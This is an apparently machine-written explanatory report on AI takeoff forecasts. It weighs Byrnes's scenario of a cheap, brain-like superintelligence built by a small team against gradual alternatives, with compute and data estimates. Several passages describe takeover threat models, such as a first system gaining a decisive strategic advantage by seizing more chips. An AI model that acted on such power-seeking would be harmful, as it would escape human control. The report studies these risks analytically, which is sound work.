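# Alternatives to a sudden brain-like AI takeoff

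## What is the sudden brain-like takeoff scenario, and what are the alternatives?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that reasons much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to AI that transforms the world. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, and researchers disagree about most of its features, including how long it would last, whether one project would get far ahead of the others, how much computing power it would need, and what kind of AI would go through it.

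A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text and then goes through further training, after which it may reason at length, use tools and handle images. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, instead expects superintelligence to come from a small group that finds a learning method like the brain's. He expects this method to need very little computing power to run and to go from an obscure prototype to superintelligence in two years at most.

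His argument depends on the difference between two ways of training a machine. In imitation learning, a system learns by reproducing examples of behaviour, as an LLM does with human text. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from a reward signal, as a chess program does when it plays itself and adjusts towards the moves that won. Both require training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

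### The scenario, claim by claim

The scenario starts from the claim that LLMs will never reach superintelligence. Byrnes sets a high bar even for AGI. His test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks no amount of extra training, data or tooling will get LLMs there, but he assumes this in the essay without arguing for it. He grants that he could be wrong, and in June 2025 he expected the answer to be clear quite soon.

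Byrnes holds that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm and that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" awaits discovery. He points to the human brain as proof that it exists. He thinks an AGI built on it would need no development work to fit it to each new job. Economists tend to assume that people must do that work, and LLM researchers often answer that AIs will do it themselves. Byrnes compares AGI to humans, who share more or less one brain design across eight billion people. When one of them wants to take up industrial design, that person just learns it, and he thinks a single AGI design would learn new jobs the same way.

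The method would also need little computing power. Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI at human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022, or roughly 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the comparison. One card might need many months to do this. He expects researchers to use around ten data-centre chips instead, still a modest purchase, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

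The scenario is alarming mainly because Byrnes thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the point where the brain-like method becomes clearly relevant to AGI from superintelligence. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. He considers a new paradigm (a basic approach to building AI, as distinct from improvements within one) clearly relevant once, for example, people use it widely for intellectual work or many of them believe it will lead to AGI soon. LLMs passed that point long ago. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025, LLM-based systems need millions of person-years of research to get from that point to superintelligence, at least thirty thousand times Byrnes's upper estimate.

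Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need little extra work to go from useful to superintelligent because, unlike an LLM, it would not rely on imitation. An LLM becomes useful early because it copies what people have already written, but he thinks this later keeps it near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like learner would start without that advantage. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from self-play alone. Most of the work was in reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took little more. He thinks anything that could stop such a learner from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from becoming useful. Once it matches a person, developers can add more artificial neurons, run it faster and copy it.

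Byrnes estimates the gap at zero to two years of calendar time. He takes zero seriously because one training run could carry a system past both thresholds in the same week. The resulting system could find out what it didn't already know, and a day of reading might take it past the best human experts in a field new to it.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Byrnes expects that loop to start, but only after the decisive step, because an AI good enough at research to redesign itself would already be good at everything else. He estimates the timing as "probably 5 to 25 years" from mid-2025, or about 2030 to 2050, and adds that nobody knows.

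Together, these claims describe the "brain in a box in a basement" of his subtitle. The developers would have little reason to release early versions, because they would not need the revenue and each month of work would improve the system so much. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world much like the present one, and the first system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the power to crush or absorb all competition if it chose to.

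### Where the idea comes from

The "box in the basement" scenario is older than LLMs. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks over whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the world, which was nicknamed "foom". Their blog posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky argued that, historically, whatever produced improvements stayed more or less fixed itself. Natural selection shaped animals, but animals almost never changed how natural selection worked. People invented science and machines, but they have not rebuilt the human brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the very thing that makes the improvements, and Yudkowsky saw two possible results. If the AI is too weak to make useful changes to itself, its ability stays flat. Above some threshold, each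 improvement makes the next one easier, and its ability rises sharply.

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and set up a team to do that. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson argued that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users before it works well, so no small team can get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, since better software didn't improve the engineers' brains. That is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't answer Hanson's general point. Byrnes's idea of a simple core directly contradicts that point, because if intelligence rests on thousands of small insights, someone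 working in a basement is unlikely to discover it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a formula in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the wording of *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, it runs:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom offered no unit for intelligence, so the formula can't produce forecasts, but it can distinguish between takeoff scenarios. If both terms stay constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the AI itself supplies the effort, so that optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes exponential unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

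A steep rise can therefore come about in two ways. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and climbing, but optimization power climbs faster because automated researchers multiply. In Byrnes's scenario, optimization power hardly changes, but recalcitrance drops once someone finds the right paradigm. A handful of people can then do what millions of person-years of work could not. Byrnes thus reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion without the self-improvement that the original argument relied on.

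The opposing view also became more precise. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for what he called slow takeoff: world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

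In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a companion post, Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He concludes that somebody will build the worse version first, so the world will already be in upheaval when the better one arrives. He thinks history supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The research group AI Impacts looked for past periods that Christiano's test would count as fast, in which world output doubled without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since. Figures for the prehistoric economy are rough, so the finding is more reliable for the last five thousand years than for the two earlier periods.

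Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly objected that an earlier system with 95 percent of the technology might have less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, chimpanzee brains share nearly all of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees don't build power stations. Christiano replied that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for doing science, so a large gain could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies compete to make their systems useful and will find such gains as they go. Neither changed the other's mind much, but their views are closer than the labels suggest. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano himself gives fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

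Yudkowsky also made a narrower objection that seriously weakens Christiano's test. World output depends on regulators, habits and supply chains as well as on what AI can do. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until the world ended abruptly, partly because governments could delay driverless cars for longer than AI would take to reach superintelligence. AI could then improve smoothly in the laboratory and still fail the test, because the economy would never have doubled within four years. It is therefore better to separate AI progress from economic growth. In this report, a gradual takeoff is one in which weaker systems of the same kind are already in wide use and transform the economy before the strongest appear. A sudden takeoff lasts from days to about two years and comes with little warning.

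### Five claims that can come apart

Byrnes's takeoff is sudden, brain-like, local, cheap and fairly soon, where "local" means that one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. None of these five properties implies any of the others, though people who discuss the scenario often accept or reject them together.

*AI 2027* describes a sudden takeoff that isn't brain-like, in which LLMs remake the world within months. A brain-like takeoff could also be gradual. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected in a reply to Byrnes's post that the first brain-like systems would be inefficient, run on huge clusters, and probably work alongside LLMs, so the new method would go through years of being only partly useful.

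A cheap method makes it harder for a takeoff to stay local, because more groups can use it. Byrnes expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. In his account, power stays in one place because the takeoff is fast and the first system can turn a small lead into a large one by seizing more chips. If the same cheap method needed ten years to mature, it would leak, and half the computer science departments in the world would be running it. An expensive method could be very local if a single company owned the only data centre big enough to run it.

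Timing is a separate question. Byrnes's own range extends to about 2050, and he complains that many people consider only two positions, "LLMs within a couple of years" and "it is all hype".

The claims somewhat support each other. If training costs next to nothing, a team needs no investors, can keep quiet, and can run many experiments at once, which makes a sudden and local takeoff more likely. Someone who comes to accept the gaming card claim should therefore consider the others more likely too. But the full scenario requires every claim to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them.

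### Gradual takeoff can be fast, and it can be soon

The term "slow takeoff" has caused confusion. Bostrom used it for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, while Christiano used it for one that could be over in a few years. The LessWrong writer Raemon complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that readers take "slow" to mean "a long way off", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive at an earlier date than a sharp one, because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps to build the next, while in a sharp one nobody uses the key technology for AI development until near the end.

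Christiano had said much the same in 2018, that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the big effects to come late, counting from today. That may well be right about the forecasters of 2021, but the speed of a takeoff doesn't determine its date. Takeoff would be gradual and soon if LLMs did a large part of all office work by 2028 and superintelligence followed in 2031. It would be sudden and late if LLMs leveled off and an unknown team finished a brain-like system in 2048.

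A gradual takeoff need not be comfortable, either. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than one more year to AI well beyond human ability. In that scenario, governments would have a warning and about four years to act on it.

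"Soon" is also ambiguous, because forecasters date different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In Byrnes's scenario, the three stages happen almost at once, because superintelligence arrives before anyone has deployed its forerunners.

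### The alternatives

Deny one claim in the chain and a different future follows.

- A brain-like method arrives in steps. The core of intelligence exists, but far more than 30 person-years of work lie between the first useful system and superintelligence.
- LLMs get there first. This denies the opening claim that they cannot.
- AI that automates AI research drives a fast takeoff. Suddenness survives, but it comes from recursive self-improvement, and no brain-like breakthrough has to happen.
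- The change takes decades, because research, hardware or the wider economy holds it back. This denies "sudden", and in some versions "soon" as well.
- General ability comes from many cooperating systems, which denies that there is a single core for one project to find. Or it comes from whole brain emulation, a working computer simulation of a particular scanned brain, as Hanson expected. Emulation requires copying a brain in detail, so nobody has to discover the simple principle behind it, and it is unlikely to be cheap.
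- People prevent the takeoff or slow it down. This denies that the method will be so cheap and so easy to hide that no government or company could control it.

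## Does the human brain show that a cheap general learning method exists?

Byrnes's scenario requires a general learning method that is simple and needs little computing power, and his main evidence for one is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million small repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that all the units run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. He thinks this algorithm, with help from deeper structures such as the thalamus, produces most of human intelligence.

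Even if the cortex is not so uniform, the genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of that concerns the brain. An adult brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each would take more than 12 terabytes, some 16,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes can therefore supply only rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience, not a full list of an adult's connections.

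Evolution also had little time to add to those rules after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain that had evolved on the African savannah. Byrnes adds the example of children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and made one up, now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't start to write it, so he concludes that the brain does something quite different from imitation.

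Some medical evidence fits the idea of a general-purpose cortex. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that brains can withstand losing an entire hemisphere early in development, and that researchers have trouble finding injuries that lower general intelligence without harming some specific ability. Evolutionary psychologists once expected to find many specialised modules encoded in the genes. Gwern considers that programme a complete failure, though its supporters would disagree.

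### A short recipe can be hard to find

The brain shows that a physical system can learn this generally on about 20 watts. The genome, at 750 megabytes, makes it likely that a fairly short description of the system exists, but finding it may take a very long search. Natural selection worked on animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial, and the genome could record the results of a great deal of trial and error.

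Human researchers haven't found the description either. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, that dozens of theories disagree about what its layers do, and that some of these theories are supported by toy simulations. He takes this to mean that important ideas are still missing. He argues that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered, because good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. The Riemann example supports only the narrow point that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

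In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt questioned whether a simple method would be quick to build. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, yet they took many years of research to develop. The brain also looks far more complicated to him than an LLM.

The comparison with chimpanzees also gives a reason to doubt that the method is cheap. If evolution changed little between the two species, chimpanzees probably have most of the core method already. Gwern agrees, describing the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain because the search for major new mutations behind human intelligence has failed. A chimpanzee's brain is less than a third the size of a human's. If this view is right, the method is simple but needs enormous scale before it produces science, so it could be expensive to run.

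### How much computing does a brain do?

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough public estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most starts from the brain's parts. It multiplies estimates of the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), the signals crossing each synapse per second (0.1 to 1), and the arithmetic operations needed per signal (1 to 100), which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

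He warns that the figures are rough, that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. The figures also cover only the arithmetic for running a mind, not the memory a real machine needs or the work of writing or training its software.

If training a machine takes as much arithmetic as a brain performs in 30 years of growing up and learning a profession, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. This uses Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds. Byrnes's figure for training, 2 × 10²², is a fiftieth of that total. Spread over 30 years, it is 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range.

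The table converts these totals into time and money. It assumes a peak of 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second for an RTX 4090, the gaming card Byrnes uses as his example, and 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. It also assumes that training runs at 40 percent of the peak rate and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

| Operations needed | Where the figure comes from | One gaming card | Ten H100s | Rent on H100s |
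|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30 years at 10¹³ a second | 10 years | 1 month | $14,000 |
| 2 × 10²² | A thousandth of GPT-4 | 19 years | 2 months | $28,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 30 years at 10¹⁵ a second | 950 years | 8 years | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ | 30 years at 10¹⁷ a second | 95,000 years | 800 years | $140 million |

Byrnes's numbers are only roughly consistent. At 2 × 10²² operations, one card would need 19 years, not "many months". It would need about 19 months only if the method could use the card's fastest low-precision arithmetic, which may reach 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten H100s would need two months rather than his couple of weeks, or 23 days if they ran at their peak rate throughout. The H100 mismatch matters little to his scenario, because 50 of them would finish in 12 days and a small company can easily rent 50.

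The choice between 10²² and 10²⁴ matters more. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes explains why he prefers low estimates. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a better count of the synapses than 10¹⁵, and that one operation per signal is enough. Those assumptions lower the estimate for the brain to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations a second. He thinks a machine could manage with much less, because it can run the brain's algorithm without simulating the neurons. Similarly, a laptop does far less work when it multiplies two numbers directly than when it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes suggests that this might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he says he is giving no justification for the number. The principle is sound, but nobody can know how much computation it saves before knowing the algorithm.

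Objections to the low figure mostly concern the hardware. The brain's wiring is sparse, with each neuron connected to a tiny share of the others, and most neurons are silent at any moment. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers, so much of their capacity would go to multiplying by zero. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ sparse operations a second and counts these as equivalent to 10¹⁶ on a graphics chip. After allowing for the chips' slow access to memory, it estimates that training would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. The essay also argues that a far more efficient design is unlikely to exist, because evolution reached similar solutions in several distant lineages and AI researchers have since rediscovered them. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also gave a high estimate. When Byrnes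 wrote in 2023, their median for running a human-level AI, five years after its first demonstration, was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Memory is the other weak point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming card. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes answers that people don't use most of their knowledge at any given moment, so the machine would rarely have to look all of it up, but it would still have to store it somewhere. He gave a 75 percent chance that, after about three years of refinement, an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann could run on one gaming PC. The first version could cost far more, which would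 affect how suddenly the method arrived.

Even a correct estimate of the compute needed to run a brain is little guide to the compute needed to train one unless the two amounts are close. They are close for a human, since raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. For LLMs, one estimate that Byrnes cites puts the ratio of training compute to running compute at several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the difference. If a brain-like method inherited the LLM ratio, the basement version of the scenario would fail at the training stage, although a stolen or leaked copy could still run on cheap machines.

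Carlsmith's central estimate is consistent with much of Byrnes's claim. A $1.4 million training run is too expensive for a hobbyist, but thousands of companies could pay for it, and GPT-4's training used 20 times as much computing power in 2022. The estimates don't support much confidence that a single gaming card would be enough.

### How much data does a brain need?

A separate argument for a missing method is based on sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill level. Two essays in June 2026 took opposite sides. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times more.

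Driving shows a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel accepts that the teenager also brings 16 years of experience with the physical world, but calculates that carmakers still need 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Tesla's figures make that plausible. Its customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, which is about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, so Tesla has used about 3,500 times as many hours of experience if it learned from all that driving.

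Patel also doubts that the gap has closed much. In his view, AI companies have mostly added more and better data. They pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. He may be too pessimistic about improvements in training methods. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a better way to run the training stage in which people choose between pairs of answers. With it, fewer than 20,000 choices achieved what would otherwise take 200,000. But this tenfold gain applies to one late stage of training, and the main gap is in the trillions of tokens that come before it.

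A week before Patel's essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argued that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as comparing an untrained network with a human who learns to drive after two decades of other learning. Trained LLMs can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, which looks much more like human learning.

The best experimental support for this comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They made versions of a simple platform game that each removed something players normally rely on. One version replaced recognisable objects such as ladders, keys and monsters with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made objects with the same function look different, or rotated the game by 90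 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. The team also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. Masking most of these cues hardly affected it, because it had never used them. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

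The experiment shows that much of people's speed at a new game comes from what they already know, but it can't show how they learned it or whether they were born with it. If people learn during childhood that ladders are for climbing, they learn it from a modest amount of experience, and that efficiency still has to be explained. If evolution supplied the knowledge, it had to fit into the genome, and Patel argues that the genome's 3 gigabytes (he counts a full byte for each letter) is far too little to hold the contents of a trained model. He thinks evolution more likely tuned how the brain learns and which goals it learns from.

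### Seeing, replaying and imagining

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* gives several reasons why children might learn less efficiently from data than they seem to. One is that they take in far more than words. The retinas send the brain about 10 million bits a second, which by the age of 12 is roughly 15 times the information in the text used to train a frontier model.

Byrnes replied under the post that people who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else, although vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data that reaches a typical brain. Patel and Gwern make the same point. It is a strong one, because if the volume of visual data explained human intelligence, people without that data should be much less intelligent. Gwern adds that deaf and blind people often do worse on language tasks, but their ability to solve unfamiliar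 problems is usually normal.

Another explanation is that brains learn more from each experience by replaying it and imagining what could have happened. AI researchers use a version of this called model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and then practises in situations it has predicted. One such program, EfficientZero V2, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each and beat the human score on 15 of them. It did well in games where points come quickly but badly in those where they are rare. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a human.

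Imagined practice reduces the need for real experience but uses computing power, and the essay's main conclusion depends on this tradeoff. The essay reports a similar tradeoff in language training, where one technique uses extra computation to write new documents based on old ones and recovers up to 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times more original text. One exception is training a network briefly on simple artificial patterns before it sees any text, which saves data and also makes the later training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. But the essay predicts that gains without extra compute will run out, so closing the rest of the gap will take more compute than frontier models use now. It concludes that the compute needed is unlikely to come within a factor of 1,000 of what the best consumer graphics card could handle.

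Byrnes doesn't accept replay as an answer to the comparison with humans. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns, because no person plays that many games in any form. People also stop paying attention to the world while they replay a memory, so replay takes the place of new experience rather than adding to it.

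Byrnes also has a version of the driving example that accounts for the teenager's past. In this version, a known general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he thinks, carmakers would have used it, because that would be much easier than what they do now.

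The essay's author concedes a good deal in reply, giving a 60 percent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some familiar additions, would learn to drive as well as a human after about two years of varied driving. Two years is more than 17,000 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes's test allows. The author also agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to build a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but expects them to resemble current methods. Both sides therefore think that current AI lacks something, but they disagree about how different the missing piece is from current methods and whether it will reduce or increase the compute needed.

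The data dispute has limited bearing on how much compute training would need. Byrnes says that sample efficiency is not his main reason for expecting training to need little compute, and that he relies more on estimates of what the brain computes. A convincing explanation of the data gap would remove one argument for a new method, but it would not change the table above.

### Is the brain simply a very large network?

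The remaining explanation for how the brain learns from so little data is its size. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. If each counts as one parameter, an adjustable number in a network, the brain is 10 to 15 times as large as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion. Larger networks learn more from each example. Evolution could add neurons but couldn't give an animal a million years of experience, so we might expect it to produce a huge network trained on little data.

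Patel has a mathematical objection. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's average error in predicting the next token, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The fitted exponents are about α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget optimally between size and data, the size term A/N^α equals β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. D can therefore fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A gap of thousands or more is far larger than that, so he concludes that humans must follow a different curve.

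The calculation is right for networks that learn the way current LLMs do. Its weakness is that it relies on L, which measures how well a system predicts the next token. Gwern points out that even small, old language models seem to beat humans at this, but people still understand more than those models do. The data needed to match an LLM's prediction error may therefore be a poor estimate of the data needed to think like a person.

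Gwern's own proposal keeps the size explanation but changes the training. On this account, current LLMs quickly come to rely on memorised facts and shortcuts. A human brain has far more connections than its experience requires, and it learns in large, disruptive steps, forgetting most details and eventually arriving at simpler rules that carry over to new cases. Gwern would imitate this by training a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a small, very varied text of about 100 million words. The learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the network, would swing repeatedly between high and low. The proposal would also explain why people forget their early childhood and why savants with astonishing memories often struggle with abstract ideas.

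Nobody has tested it at close to that size. Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic or image recognition in small networks, to see whether the unusual training improves results on hard problems faster than normal training does. Byrnes grants that the picture of the brain as a gigantic LLM is coherent, but he rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life, they don't learn by true imitation, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of an LLM.

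If Gwern is right, the brain's method would need relatively little computation but a lot of memory. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 100 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters would take 6 × 10²² operations, only three times Byrnes's figure for a full training run. A hundred passes would still take less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. But at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of more than 4,000 gaming cards.

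## Would a new brain-like method arrive suddenly or in steps?

Even if someone finds a brain-like method, Byrnes's scenario also requires that at most 30 person-years of research take it from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects such a method to be only partly useful for years, and he also doubts that the next paradigm will be brain-like.

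### The first version would be a poor one

Greenblatt starts from the idea that researchers will have a weak version of the method before a complete one. Another commenter gave an evolutionary reason to agree. Natural selection works by small changes that each have to help, so the brain's method must have grown out of parts that were useful on their own. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few and get an AI that matches an unskilled worker, or one that is very expensive to run. Finding the rest could take a long time.

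A third commenter replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who study a finished brain are in the copier's position. Evolution reached the brain through working intermediate designs, but researchers may not pass through them.

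Byrnes agrees that weak versions will come first, but he expects them to be so weak that few people notice. He compares them to probabilistic programming, a way of writing software that reasons about uncertainty. It wins on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic users, but most people ignore it. His count of 30 person-years starts only when the new method does something impressive that LLMs can't do.

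That starting point moves as LLMs improve, because a new method has to be better before it impresses anyone. The method is therefore already closer to superintelligence when the gap begins. This makes Byrnes's short gap more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like that of 2025, as it does in his scenario.

### The search for a bottleneck

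Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name the bottleneck that would cause it. With that bottleneck in place, the method would have to do impressive work that is clearly on the way to AGI, yet remain short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. A shortage of neurons, speed or copies wouldn't qualify, because developers could fix it quickly. Byrnes says he can't think of a bottleneck that would qualify.

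Greenblatt suggests that the algorithm's efficiency could improve in steps. He imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, though it would beat them at some specific tasks before then. If a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, as Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing implies, this version would need 10²⁷, or 50 times what training GPT-4 took. Renting the chips would cost about $1.4 billion. Only a few companies could pay that, and they would want to earn it back. Greenblatt expects a large cluster to produce a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

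Byrnes thinks developers would remove most of the inefficiency early. He doubts anyone would sit through a year-long training run when a few months of work on the algorithm could make the same run much faster. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers on the details of the brain, which he thinks will become easy to use once somebody understands roughly how the brain works things out. Greenblatt considers that possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

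A team with 30 person-years could use the papers only for reference, because reading them all would require each person to finish about 13 every working day and do nothing else. LLMs can make searching them much faster, but that only helps if they contain the answers, and so far the papers have not settled the dispute among dozens of rival theories of the cortex.

### Mixing the new method with LLMs

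Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with what they already have. A brain-like system, unlike a human, could read a large share of everything ever written. He suggests giving it about 10²⁶ operations' worth of imitation learning on the best human data. This would make the system useful earlier, while its own way of learning was still weak, so its progress would blend into the existing trend.

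Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. He imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He expects that she would learn less, because she would repeat Bob's words when she might otherwise have noticed that she didn't understand them and asked what he meant. He accepts that predicting what Bob would say helps Alice, but he distinguishes prediction from copying. Greenblatt replied that the label doesn't matter. He argued that LLMs trained on miscellaneous code get better at many other things, and that developers need only find some way to use human data, whether or not the brain's own algorithm could use it directly.

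Byrnes is equally sceptical about attaching brain-like parts to an LLM. He believes the cortex's learning algorithm is the part that matters, and that LLM researchers already know about the others, such as learning from rewards.

Greenblatt has the better case on mixing. LLMs already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and so did AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, which started from human games. A company with a promising new learner and a huge store of text would surely try the combination. This would smooth the takeoff unless every mixture turned out no better than an LLM. Byrnes predicts that outcome, but he offers only what he calls an intuitive argument.

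### What Go shows

Byrnes argues that the gap would be short, citing AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. Greenblatt gives figures for the same family of programs.

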